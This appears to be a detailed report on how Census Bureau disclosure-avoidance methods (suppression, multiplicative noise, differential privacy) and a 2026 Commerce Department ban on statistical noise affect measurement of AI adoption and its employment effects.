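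Most studies of AI's effect on jobs look for changes in employment, which published ranges can exaggerate or hide. Suppose the bureau had withheld the exact figures for the county where warehouse employment fell from 500 to 420. It would have published a range of 500 to 999 for the first year and 250 to 499 for the second. A researcher who used the midpoints would see a fall of 375 jobs, almost five times the real one. If employment had instead fallen from 480 to 400, both years would be in the same range and the researcher would see no change. Adding-up constraints would reduce such errors, but only where enough neighbouring cells were public.

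### A secret factor for every establishment

Evans and colleagues proposed a way to publish more cells. The agency gives each establishment a multiplier and applies it to the establishment's figures before adding up the tables. In their illustration every multiplier is close to either 1.1 or 0.9, although an agency would keep the real size secret. The agency adjusts all of a company's establishments in the same direction, because otherwise the increases and decreases might cancel out and reveal the company's total. Increases and decreases are equally likely, so the noise averages zero. Each establishment has the same multiplier in every table, so a cell that appears in several tables always has the same value, and the agency doesn't need to coordinate patterns of hidden cells.

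Noise distorts a total most when one establishment dominates it, which is also when the risk of disclosure is greatest. In one of their examples, an establishment with a value of 10,000 is grouped with two others with values of 300 and 200, and the published total is 10.4 percent above the true one. In another, the establishments have values of 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000, and the noise raises some values and lowers others. These changes partly cancel out, leaving an error of 3.6 percent.

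How well the noise cancels depends on how evenly the total is spread, as well as on the number of establishments. If every multiplier is either 1.1 or 0.9 and each establishment belongs to a different company, the standard deviation of the noise, as a share of the total, is

10% × √(sum of the squared values) ÷ (sum of the values)

| Cell | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|
| One establishment | 10% |
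| The three warehouses with 320, 60 and 40 workers | 7.8% |
| 25 establishments of equal size | 2% |
| 100 establishments, one with half of all the jobs | 5% |
| 100 establishments of equal size | 1% |

For the warehouse county, 7.8 percent is about 33 workers. That is far below the roughly 2,800 that the simplest differentially private method would need, because multiplicative noise is proportional to each establishment's size. But multiplicative noise offers no comparable privacy guarantee. A rival who saw 352 published for a single warehouse, and knew that the multiplier was either 1.1 or 0.9, could work out that the true figure was either 320 or 391. Even a rough idea of the warehouse's size would then be enough to tell which was correct.

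In a sample survey, the agency adds noise only to the part of the estimate that represents the respondent itself. A respondent with a weight of 60 represents itself and 59 other businesses, so 10 percent noise changes its weighted contribution by less than 0.2 percent. The weighting already protects its data. Large firms usually lack this protection because most business surveys are designed to include all of the largest firms, so these firms have a weight of 1 and receive the full noise.

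Multiplicative noise suits headcounts, payrolls and spending but not yes-or-no answers. If AI users count as 1 and others as 0, multiplying by 1.1 leaves every 0 unchanged and turns every 1 into 1.1, so it hides nothing. A firm that spends nothing on AI also still appears to spend nothing. For counts of AI users, an agency could use random rounding instead. With rounding to multiples of five, a count of 3 has a 60 percent chance of becoming 5 and otherwise becomes 0, so the result is right on average. A more elaborate version called controlled rounding also keeps the rows and columns adding up. *Methods for Tabular Data* describes it as uncommon among US agencies, though the Social Security Administration uses it.

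### How the noise affects changes over time

The Census Bureau has also used multiplicative noise in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which it produces from the LEHD records. The indicators cover employment, hires, separations and earnings by county, industry and worker characteristics such as age and education. The Economic Innovation Group quotes their developers as saying that the indicators could not have been published without such methods.

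Each establishment keeps the same factor permanently in these indicators. This matters greatly for research on AI because it preserves proportional changes within an establishment. Suppose the automated warehouse has a factor of 1.1. Its 400 workers appear as 440 and its later 320 as 352, so the published figures fall by 20 percent, as the true ones do. If the agency drew a new factor each year, the published figures could fall by 35 percent, from 440 to 288, or by only 2 percent, from 360 to 352.

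The change in a whole cell is nearly as accurate. If the two smaller warehouses have factors of 0.9 and 1.1, the county's published total goes from 538 to 450. Both totals are too high by at least 30, but the fall of 88 is close to the true fall of 80. However, a rival can also learn almost exactly how fast a dominant employer is growing or shrinking, which may be as sensitive as its size.

### County Business Patterns from 2007

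County Business Patterns switched to multiplicative noise with the 2007 data. Each published figure has a flag: G if noise changed it by less than 2 percent, H if by 2 to 5 percent, and J if by 5 percent or more. The rules for the riskiest cells then changed several times.

| Data for | Employment and payroll in risky cells | Number of establishments |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2006 | Withheld, with a range for employment | Published |
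| 2007–2014 | Noise added; cells changed by 5 percent or more withheld | Published |
| 2015–2016 | Cells changed by 5 percent or more published with a flag | Published |
| From 2017 | Cells with fewer than three establishments left out entirely | Published only for cells with three or more |

The switch did not immediately close the gaps, because the bureau withheld the cells with the most noise until 2015. Eckert and colleagues found that more than half of the most detailed cells were still suppressed in these years, and that the share fell after 2014. It is hard to tell exactly how much the noise helped, because the same paper reports that the two flags for withheld figures applied to only about 20 percent of the rows in the county files. Those files also include broader industries, and the two numbers are difficult to reconcile.

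The 2017 rule created a different problem by removing cells with only one or two establishments from the files. The Census Bureau had previously published the number of establishments even in those cells, according to its *County Business Patterns* page for that year. A missing row can now mean that a county has no warehouses, or that it has one or two, and Eckert and colleagues concluded that they couldn't apply their method directly to the new data. The bureau also replaced the symbol "D", for disclosure, with "S", for data that don't meet publication standards. As in BTOS, users can't tell from the symbol whether data were withheld for confidentiality.

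Even without noise, these figures would contain errors that matter for studying AI. About 6 percent of incoming administrative records show a payroll but no employment, and the bureau usually estimates the number of workers from the average wage for the industry and area. If a firm replaces many junior staff with AI and keeps a few highly paid employees, this method will overestimate its remaining jobs. For companies that don't report on each of their sites, the bureau divides total employment among the sites by estimated size. The loss of 80 jobs at one automated warehouse could then appear as a small loss at every warehouse in the chain.

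Before 2026 the bureau was also working on a replacement for multiplicative noise. Its web page on business data offered demonstration tables that the bureau described as "provably private", and recorded webinars on how it planned to apply newer noise methods to economic data. There seem to be no published measurements of the tables' accuracy like those for the 2020 census, so it isn't possible to say how accurate the small cells were. According to a notice on the same page, last revised in June 2026, the page's guidance is out of date because of the Commerce Department's ban on noise.

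### Why the missing cells distort research on AI

The dominance rule and the p-percent rule both remove cells in which one employer is much larger than the rest. Large firms also use AI more than most, so the tables are most likely to be blank where AI use is highest. These gaps can bias averages, whereas random gaps would only leave researchers with less data.

Suppose 100 counties each have 500 warehouse workers. In 40 of them one large warehouse dominates, so the agency withholds their employment figures. Warehouses adopt AI in 20 of those 40 counties but in only six of the other 60, and wherever they do, warehouse employment falls by 10 percent. The true loss is 1,300 jobs, or 2.6 percent, but the published figures show a loss of 300 jobs, or 1 percent.

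A researcher who knew which counties had adopted AI could still compare adopters with non-adopters among the published counties and correctly find a 10 percent fall. But that estimate applies to all counties only if AI has the same effect in places with and without a dominant employer. If large warehouses automate more thoroughly than small ones, or move displaced workers into other jobs more easily, the estimate will be wrong for the places where most of the change is happening.

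The tests also depend on employment, so automation can change whether a cell appears. Suppose p is 12 in the warehouse county. Before automation, 12 percent of the largest warehouse's 400 workers is 48, which is more than the remainder of 40, so the agency withholds the cell. After automation cuts the warehouse's workforce to 320, 12 percent is 38.4, so the agency publishes the cell. The county's total appears only after the jobs have gone, so nobody can measure the fall from the published data. The reverse happens when a dominant employer grows, for example if AI makes a large firm more competitive and it takes business from its neighbours. A study that uses only cells published in both years will tend to miss the places where the largest employer changed most.

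The three-establishment minimum causes a similar problem. If a county has three warehouses and automation helps the largest drive the smallest out of business, the county's row disappears. A researcher who treats the missing row as zero will record the loss of every warehouse job in the county, while one who ignores it will record no loss.

Multiplicative noise also distorts figures most in cells with a dominant employer, but researchers can reduce the distortion by pooling counties, as they can with differentially private noise. If those cells were suppressed, researchers would have no figures to pool.

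## How much detail survives in surveys of AI use

County Business Patterns omits small cells mainly to protect confidentiality. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) could not provide most local figures even without privacy rules, because only about 20,000 businesses reply every two weeks, which leaves local samples too small.

### Who replies, and which firms drop out of local tables

Each year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employer businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. Each panel gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks, so a business receives it four or five times before the bureau replaces the sample. According to its methodology, the bureau samples the same share of businesses in every state and sector. A state with 0.5 percent of the country's businesses therefore supplies about 100 of the 20,000 replies.

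The published tables cover the nation, sectors, subsectors, states, the 25 largest metropolitan areas, size classes, and size classes within sectors (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). No table combines state and sector, although the bureau uses both to draw the sample.

Most Census Bureau business surveys give large firms a better chance of selection, but BTOS does not. Allen calculates that firms with at least 250 employees supplied only 2.2 percent of responses in late 2025, or about 440 per survey, even though they employ more than half of all workers. Many of these firms then drop out of the state tables because they operate in several states. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) explains that the bureau reaches businesses mainly through company email addresses, and that large companies said in interviews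 that listing a contact for every site would be a heavy burden they were unwilling to take on. The bureau also did not want to guess how to divide one company's answer among states.

The state file on AI use puts multi-state firms in a separate "XX" row, which shows how many of them use AI but not where. *Business AI use by state* leaves this row off its map of the results. Suppose 60 percent of a state's warehouse workers work for national chains, 40 percent of which use AI, and the rest work for local firms, 15 percent of which do. If chains and local firms each have similar headcounts whether or not they use AI, 30 percent of the state's warehouse workers are at firms that use it, but a state table would show 15 percent. Privacy rules don't cause this gap, so relaxing them would not close it.

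### AI use from late 2025 to November 2026

Between 17 and 20 percent of businesses were using AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Census Bureau surveys. The share rose from 17.3 percent in the fortnight ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the fortnight ending 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of Business Trends and Outlook Survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied. Businesses had predicted some of this growth. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis finding reported by TechInformed.

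Large firms use AI most. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and found an AI use rate of 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. The rate was 21.1 percent among firms with five to nine employees and slightly higher, at 23.3 percent, among those with one to four.

The wording of the question has changed twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of businesses said yes. The figure rose to 17.3 percent once the question covered any business function. That change raised the rate by 159 percent in manufacturing but only 47 percent in professional services. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The first two results under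 that wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new term seems to have made little difference nationally.

The sampling error in a national rate of 25 percent is about 0.3 points in a simple random sample of 20,000. The 2025 wording change moved the figure by more than 20 times as much. Differences in who replies could matter as much as the wording. If AI users were one and a half times as likely as other businesses to answer, a true rate of 18 percent would appear as 25 percent. The bureau adjusts its weights for differences in response by state, sector and size, but its top size group is 20 or more employees, so a firm of 25 people gets the same adjustment for size as one of 25,000.

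Below the national level, random variation is easy to mistake for real change. In January and February 2026, the AI use rate in health care and social assistance fell from 21.6 to 18.6 percent and then rose to 21.8 percent within four weeks. The figures probably moved because each fortnight's survey goes to a different panel, since businesses are unlikely to have dropped AI and taken it up again so quickly. Kent Applied therefore averages 12 weeks at a time, which covers all six panels but blurs sudden changes.

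Willison also revisits a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo that seemed to show AI use at large companies falling from about 14 to 12 percent. A single survey of 440 large firms has a sampling error of about 1.5 points at that rate. The chart averaged several surveys, which reduces the error, but the bureau had replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, about when the line peaked, so some of the apparent fall may reflect a different set of firms.

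Imprecise survey estimates can make AI use look stable when it is changing. The Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in AI use in the information sector over the six months to May 2026. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, puts the standard errors of sector estimates at about 1 to 3 percentage points. With a standard error of 3 points in each survey, a rise of less than about 7 points between two surveys could go undetected.

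### What businesses report about jobs

From 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, the bureau asked all six panels additional questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses replied, a response rate of around 10 percent. A similar supplement two years earlier received about 164,500 replies, a rate of 16 percent.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of firms in the new supplement used AI, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) compares the two supplements' answers on how AI had affected total employment in the previous six months.

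| Effect of AI on the business's employment | Dec 2023 to Feb 2024 | Nov 2025 to Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |

These look like shares of AI users, not of all businesses, because the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists the respondents to this question as businesses that reported using AI. On that reading, the share of all businesses reporting that AI had reduced their headcount rose from about 0.13 to 0.36 percent, even though the share among AI users fell, because AI use grew from about 5 percent of businesses in the first period to 18 percent in the second. Part of the rise comes from the broader wording, which counts more businesses as users.

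Other answers suggest that AI is taking over more tasks at the businesses where it replaces employees' work. About 10 percent of businesses using AI said it performed a task that an employee used to do. Among those businesses, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4 to 7.1 percent in two years. But if 117,000 businesses replied, about 21,000 used AI, 2,100 had used it to replace a task and only 150 had used it to replace a large number, an average of about three per state.

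North Carolina's analysis shows how quickly small samples limit state-level detail. The state's AI use rate was 18.9 percent, compared with 17.9 percent nationally, a difference the department describes as within the margin of error. The department also says the state's businesses were slightly more likely than the national average to have replaced a larger number of tasks. Because North Carolina has roughly 3 percent of US businesses, the comparison of tasks replaced probably rests on fewer than 70 replies.

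The individual answers contain more information than the tables. Bonney and colleagues found that, among AI-using firms, those that used AI in more business functions or had invested more in changing their operations were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for these two factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and the number of kinds of task for which workers used AI.

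### What other surveys add

The Annual Business Survey has more replies but older data. In its 2018 round, which covered 850,000 firms, fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of five AI-related technologies, such as machine vision or voice recognition. Weighted by employment, the figure was just over 18 percent, according to abstracts of Census Bureau working papers. In the 2019 round, most AI users reported no change in headcount. Firms in that round that had adopted AI, robotics or other automation technologies had 11.4 percent higher labour productivity than others.

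BTOS rates are not directly comparable with published Annual Business Survey rates, because BTOS includes businesses that answered "do not know" in the total and the Annual Business Survey leaves them out. In North Carolina, 10.4 percent gave that answer, and leaving them out would raise the state's BTOS rate from 18.9 to 21.1 percent.

Studies that do not rely on managers' explanations may find effects that these questions miss. One Census Bureau working paper followed manufacturers between 2017 and 2021 and concluded that industrial AI led them to shed labour in the short run.

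Outside the United States, central banks and universities often survey executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives at American, British, German and Australian firms. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

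Much of the gap between 69 and 18 percent comes from which firms take part. The British figures come from a Bank of England panel of firms with at least ten employees, and the American ones from an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey in which large firms supply 27 percent of responses, against 2.2 percent in BTOS. Recruiting more large firms gives a better picture of how many workers AI could reach, but it also weakens a protection, because a rival can be almost certain that a large local employer took part. Detail is limited too, since 6,000 executives divided among four countries and 19 sectors average fewer than 80 per cell.

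*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, a UK government survey (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covers spending on AI, the percentage of staff using it and expected changes to the workforce by 2030. These figures are more useful than yes-or-no answers for studying effects on jobs, but one large firm's spending can dominate the total in a small cell, a problem the p-percent rule is designed to detect.

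### How many replies a cell needs

The BTOS removes any cell whose relative standard error exceeds 50 percent. In a simple random sample, if 18 percent of businesses use AI, this rule removes cells with fewer than about 18 replies. For an answer that only 2 percent give, such as reporting job cuts due to AI, it removes cells with fewer than about 196. In both cases, the rule in effect requires three or four respondents who gave that answer.

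The job question applies only to AI users, so finding 196 of them takes about 1,090 replies. The next table divides the supplement's 117,000 replies evenly among the cells at each level, assuming that 18 percent of respondents use AI and 2 percent of those users report job cuts.

| Level of detail | Number of cells | Replies per cell | AI users | AI users reporting job cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
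| Nation | 1 | 117,000 | 21,000 | 420 |
| Sector | 19 | 6,200 | 1,100 | 22 |
| State | 52 | 2,250 | 405 | 8 |
| State by sector | 988 | 118 | 21 | 0.4 |
| County | about 3,140 | 37 | 7 | 0.1 |
| County by sector | about 60,000 | 2 | 0.4 | under 0.01 |

The bureau could publish an estimate of job cuts for a state of average size, but not for states with less than about 0.9 percent of the country's businesses, which are probably around 20 of the 52 (counting the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico). If it pooled 12 weeks of replies, it could easily publish AI use by state and sector for an average cell. With a single fortnight's replies, about 20 per cell, the average cell would only just qualify, and most cells are smaller than average. A table by county and sector, which would be needed to show a cluster of automated warehouses, would have about two replies per cell even after pooling.

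These figures don't account for weights or the removal of multi-state firms, both of which make the problem worse. Even some national figures fall short. Bonney and colleagues left the employment-weighted rate for agriculture and forestry out of their chart of AI use by sector because of concerns about data quality.

The precision rule also protects some respondents' privacy. A cell with only three AI users passes only if they make up more than a quarter of its respondents, so the rule suppresses most cells that would expose a few identifiable adopters. But it fails when every respondent in a cell gives the same answer. If all three respondents in a cell use AI, the estimated standard error is zero and the 100 percent figure passes, even though it reveals each respondent's answer. The bureau needs a separate confidentiality check for such cells.

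The bureau marks a cell "S" whether it withheld the figure because it is imprecise or to protect a respondent, but the reason matters when readers can work out the figure by subtraction. The three answers on employment add up to 100 percent, so if only "decreased" is missing from a state's table, anyone can calculate it. This does no harm if the figure was withheld because it is imprecise, and the bureau just notes in its methodology that figures derived by subtraction have the same limitations. If the bureau withheld the figure to protect a respondent, it must hide a second answer too.

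Withholding imprecise figures also biases the published ones. Suppose each of 100 areas has 150 AI-using businesses among its respondents, and AI has caused job cuts at exactly 2 percent of AI-using businesses everywhere. An area's sample will contain three businesses with such cuts on average, but the rule requires at least four. The bureau would publish figures for only about 35 areas, and those figures would average 3.3 percent. A researcher who pooled them would overestimate job cuts by more than half. Publishing imprecise estimates with their standard errors would avoid this bias, though the bureau would still have to withhold cells that put a respondent's confidentiality at risk.

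### Privacy noise compared with sampling error

The bureau could instead protect its counts with differential privacy, adding noise from the Laplace distribution. In a cell with 100 replies and 18 percent AI use, the number of AI users varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.18 × 0.82), or 3.84. At an ε of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41. The two errors are independent, so their combined standard deviation is √(3.84² + 1.41²), or only 4.09.

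| Cell | Sampling error in the count | With noise, ε = 1 | With noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,250 businesses, 18% use AI | 18.2 | 18.3 | 23.1 |
| 100 businesses, 18% use AI | 3.84 | 4.09 | 14.7 |
| 19 businesses, 18% use AI | 1.67 | 2.19 | 14.2 |
| 200 AI users, 2% report job cuts | 1.98 | 2.43 | 14.3 |

Even in the last two rows, where the cells only just pass the precision rule, noise at an ε of 1 raises the error by about a quarter to a third. So in a survey that already withholds its least precise estimates, moderate noise would reduce accuracy only a little. At an ε of 0.1, however, the noise would swamp the estimates in all but the largest cells.

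The total privacy budget is one reason not to rely on this comparison. A single answer about AI can count towards up to seven published tables, from the national figure to the one for the business's subsector. If the bureau divided an ε of 1 equally among seven tables, the total error in the cell of 100 would be 10.6, not 4.09. A total budget would also have to cover the rest of the 24-question questionnaire, which each business gets four or five times a year.

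Survey weights are the other reason. Response rates differ, so some respondents count for much more than others in the published rate. Suppose 20 of the 100 respondents have weights five times those of the other 80. Each of those 20 can move the estimate by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point if all weights were equal. Hiding such a respondent takes noise with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, even if the total weight is public. The unequal weights also raise the sampling error to 5.1 points, so the combined error is about 6.5 points, compared with 4.1 under equal weights.

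The bureau would have to set the noise for the largest weight that any respondent could have, rather than the largest in that cell. One business's reply also affects other businesses' weights, because the bureau spreads the weight of non-respondents across the businesses that answered in the same state and size group. In a group of ten equally weighted respondents, losing one raises the weights of the other nine by about 11 percent. Standard noise calculations that treat each business's contribution as separate would understate how much one business can change the results.

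Weighting by employment causes the largest problem. In a cell whose respondents represent 10,000 workers, a firm with 2,000 workers can change the employment-weighted rate by 20 percentage points. Hiding that firm's answer with differential privacy at an ε of 1 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of 28 points, too much for the rate to be useful.

### How errors in AI use hide its effects

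Economists who study AI and jobs often test whether employment grew more slowly in places where more businesses use AI. Errors in the measure of AI use make that relationship look weaker than it is, because some counties appear to be heavy users only by chance, and employment there grows as it does elsewhere.

If the errors are random and unrelated to true AI use or to employment, the estimated slope equals the true slope multiplied by

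variance of true AI use ÷ (variance of true AI use + variance of the error)

Suppose true AI use varies across counties with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the survey measures it with random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. True differences between counties then make up 16 ÷ (16 + 9), or 0.64, of the variance in measured use. If each extra 10 points of AI use lowers employment by 1 percent, a researcher using the survey will typically estimate a fall of 0.64 percent.

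Sampling error would cause most of this shrinkage in the slope. When 18 percent of businesses use AI, a county needs about 164 replies to get the error down to 3 points. With that many replies, the estimated slope would be 64 percent of its true size. Adding noise to the counts at an ε of 1 would lower that only to 62 percent, though an ε of 0.1 would lower it to 16 percent. With the 37 replies that an average county supplied to the supplement, sampling error alone would shrink the slope to 29 percent of its true size. A researcher with access to the confidential answers would have the same problem, because the county would still have only 37 replies.

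Because the size of the error is known, the researcher can correct the estimate in two ways. One is to divide the slope by the fraction, which widens the margin of error. The other is to use one BTOS panel's estimate of a county's AI use to predict another's. The six panels contain different businesses, so their sampling errors are unrelated and the prediction keeps only the variation the two panels share. Either method would also work for differentially private noise of a published size, but neither can recover figures for a county that the bureau has withheld.

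Comparing individual businesses avoids sampling error in the measure of AI use, because each business reports its own use. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) also asks each business how its employment has changed, although mistaken answers would still weaken the measured relationship between AI use and employment. The Foundation for American Innovation wants to make similar comparisons possible for workers by adding three monthly questions on AI to the Current Population Survey, which already records their jobs, hours and earnings.

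The corrections also fail when the errors are not random. Yin and Ogut (2026) studied measures of AI exposure built from conversations with AI systems, whose users are not a representative sample of workers. Running the same analysis on different platforms' data changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. Data from the consumer and business versions of one company's product gave effects in opposite directions. Reweighting the data to match the workforce shrank the estimates by 42 to 93 percent.

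Statistical models can fill in estimates for counties with too few observations, but they introduce their own errors. In *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated AI use for every US county from records of activity on Microsoft's systems, using information from neighbouring counties when a county's own sample was small. If warehouses in one small county automate and those in neighbouring counties do not, such a model will pull the county's estimate towards its neighbours'.

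## What happened when the United States banned statistical noise

On 4 June 2026 the US Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using noise to protect respondents. Department Administrative Order 216-26 (DAO 216-26) took effect the same day and covers every statistical product the two agencies publish. They now have to protect small cells by publishing less detail, and the first releases under the order give some evidence of what is lost.

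### What the order bans and what it allows

The Commerce Department defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The order bans it and makes coarsening the preferred method for every product. Agencies may suppress a figure only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or when coarsening would make the statistics far less accurate or usable. In the warehouse county, the bureau would have to consider publishing employment as "250 to 499" before withholding it. Agencies must now rely on coarsening more than they used to. They had generally combined it with other methods instead of using it as the main protection, according to the Population Reference Bureau, a non-profit research organisation (PRB (2026)).

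The order doesn't override any statute, so Title 13 still applies. It tells the heads of both agencies to evaluate, with the department's lawyers, which laws apply to each product before publishing it. The department seems to think that agencies have protected some products more than the law requires. Its spokesperson told NPR that agencies had used noise indiscriminately, "even when not mandated by law", but gave no examples when asked (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

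The order names no specific techniques, so the Census Bureau had to decide which ones count as noise. Its Disclosure Review Board, an internal committee of 12 people who clear official releases, issued the first rules in July, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). Bureau leaders explained them on 2 August at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large conference in Boston. Two accounts of that session agree on the main points: Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, and Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*

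| Method | Status under the bureau's rules |
|---|---|
| Rounding, grouping and ranges | Preferred |
| Suppression | Allowed as a last resort |
| Random subsampling (making a table from a random part of the records) | Allowed |
| Probabilistic rounding (rounding up or down at random) | Allowed if a senior committee approves it for that product, but not for the 2030 census |
| Synthetic data for testing code, filling in missing answers or modelling small areas | Allowed |
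| Synthetic data as the published product | Barred |
| Swapping | Barred |
| Differential privacy and other formally private methods | Barred |
| Other random changes to values, such as the multiplicative noise in County Business Patterns | Barred |

Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the bureau, said that swapping counts as noise because it changes the values in protected records. Random subsampling and probabilistic rounding are acceptable because they leave the records intact. But the Laplace mechanism also leaves every record intact, because it changes only the total. Probabilistic rounding does much the same thing when it turns a count of 12 into 10 or 15 by chance. The reason the bureau has given therefore doesn't explain why its rules treat these two methods differently.

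Some work falls outside the order. The Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics can still share data with one another under existing law. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, the order applies only to new products, and the bureau can keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Outside researchers' reports from research data centres may use noise if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the author's own, as may conference papers, journal articles and working papers by the bureau's staff. According to Brookings' *What’s the noise?*, the exemption also covers a synthetic version of one of the bureau's household surveys, whose users can have their results validated.

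### The dispute that led to the order

Opponents of noise first went to court. In March 2021 Alabama sued the Commerce Department, arguing that differential privacy would leave the state with inaccurate data for drawing its electoral districts. The bureau's defence included Abowd's account of the re-identification experiment. In June a panel of three federal judges refused to block the method, because the bureau had not yet published the data and Alabama could not show that the data would harm the state. Alabama later dropped the case.

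America First Legal, a conservative legal group, brought further suits in 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 case, filed in Florida for local Republican groups, it argues that using differential privacy in the 2020 census was unlawful. It also challenges how the bureau estimated the number of residents in dormitories, nursing homes and similar places that had not supplied a count.

The researchers danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued in 2022 that the conflict over the 2020 census was only partly about how much error the noise caused. Many users had treated census counts as exact, although the counts had always contained mistakes and had been altered by swapping since 1990. Differential privacy made the uncertainty explicit, and some users concluded that the bureau was damaging good data. Statisticians and users disagreed about what a census count is, so better measurements of the error did little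 to restore trust.

Their account fits the reasons officials have since given for the ban. According to Jarosz and colleagues, bureau leaders said the department wanted to maintain public trust, that noise changes figures in ways that are hard to explain, and that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal statistics, had repeatedly raised concerns. If boyd and Sarathy are right, though, removing the noise will make the figures look exact even though they still contain errors. In county populations, counting mistakes caused far larger errors than the noise did.

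As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have challenged the order itself in court, and the department has shown no sign of withdrawing it. NPR points out that a new administration could revoke it before the 2030 census.

### A seven-week delay to the main household survey

The order's clearest effect so far has been on the American Community Survey, the bureau's large annual survey of households. The survey has no questions about AI, but it was the first major product whose methods the bureau had to replace. The bureau normally publishes each year's results the following September, and it planned last year's release for 11 September (Delaware Office of State Planning Coordination, 2025). On 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a date for the 2025 results because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project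 (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce complaining of an "indefinite delay".

The delay lasted about seven weeks. On 29 October the bureau published the results for areas with at least 65,000 people, and a smaller set of tables for areas with at least 20,000. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), by the Connecticut data organisation CTData, compared a sample of tables with small cells with the same tables from the previous four years. It found "no conclusive evidence" of a systematic loss of data.

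That is better than many users had expected. In September Mark Mather of the Population Reference Bureau wrote in *ACS Data Delay* (2026), an online discussion among data users, that "some loss of detail seems unavoidable", especially for small places and small population groups. The October results don't show whether he was right about small places, because they leave out every area with fewer than 20,000 people.

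CTData looked only at whether figures were available, so its comparison doesn't show whether they were more accurate or how well they protected respondents. Areas this large may never have needed much noise, or the bureau may have published the same detail with weaker protection, and the published tables look the same in either case.

The five-year estimates, which pool five annual surveys and cover much smaller areas, will be a better test. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027. They usually appear in December, but last year's were also due in late January, so the date is weak evidence of a further delay. The release will still be only a partial test, because four of its five years of data will have the old protection. Jarosz and colleagues expect the 2025–2029 file to be the first made entirely without noise.

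### Business and workforce data

The order's effects on business and workforce data differ widely, because some series never used noise and others depended on it.

| Product | What it covers | What the bureau plans |
|---|---|---|
| Most economic indicators | Regular national figures such as retail sales | No change, because suppression already protects them |
| Quarterly Financial Report | Income and balance sheets of US companies | A return to suppression |
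| County Business Patterns | Establishments, jobs and payroll by county and industry | Noise barred, alternatives under study |
| Products from the LEHD records | Hires, departures, earnings and moves between jobs | Noise continues until the bureau revises its agreements with states |

The Quarterly Financial Report should be the easiest to change. Its figures cover broad industries nationwide, so suppression shouldn't remove much.

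County Business Patterns is the hardest of these products to replace. The bureau hasn't chosen a new method, though Jarosz and colleagues report that it is considering "tiered access", which would give some users more detail than the public. It could go back to suppression, but that would bring back the gaps in the older files. Under the order, coarsening should come first, which would probably mean publishing ranges and broader industries. For example, a table of warehouses by county might become one of transport and warehousing by county, and then by group of counties.

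Products made from LEHD records are temporarily exempt from the ban. The records come from state unemployment insurance systems, and about a dozen states' agreements with the bureau require it to add noise. The department's order didn't cancel those agreements. Hart explains that the bureau treats the whole collection as one product, so it will keep adding noise to every state's figures until it has revised the agreements. As a result, the series that show most directly whether workers leave automating industries are still available at the old level of detail.

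CTData's *Differential Privacy* reproduces a longer list by Abowd of products that had relied on such protection. It includes many economic census tables, Business Dynamics Statistics (which track how establishments open, close, grow and shrink) and Business Formation Statistics (monthly counts of applications to start a business). Not every listed product has been interrupted. The bureau scheduled a new release of Business Formation Statistics for 14 October, according to *Census Bureau Sets Oct. 29 Release for 2025 ACS 1-Year Estimates* (2026). Bureau leaders said in August that the order would not end any product, but a product can continue with far fewer cells.

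### The 2030 census

Before the order, the bureau had been comparing ten ways to protect each census block's total population in the 2030 census. They included suppression, two kinds of rounding, three versions of swapping, synthetic data and several ways of adding noise, according to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. Most of those are now unavailable. The bureau plans to release a demonstration product in 2027, take comments on it and make decisions in 2028. The product will include a simulated version of the confidential census file, so outside researchers can compare the protected tables with the simulated records behind them.

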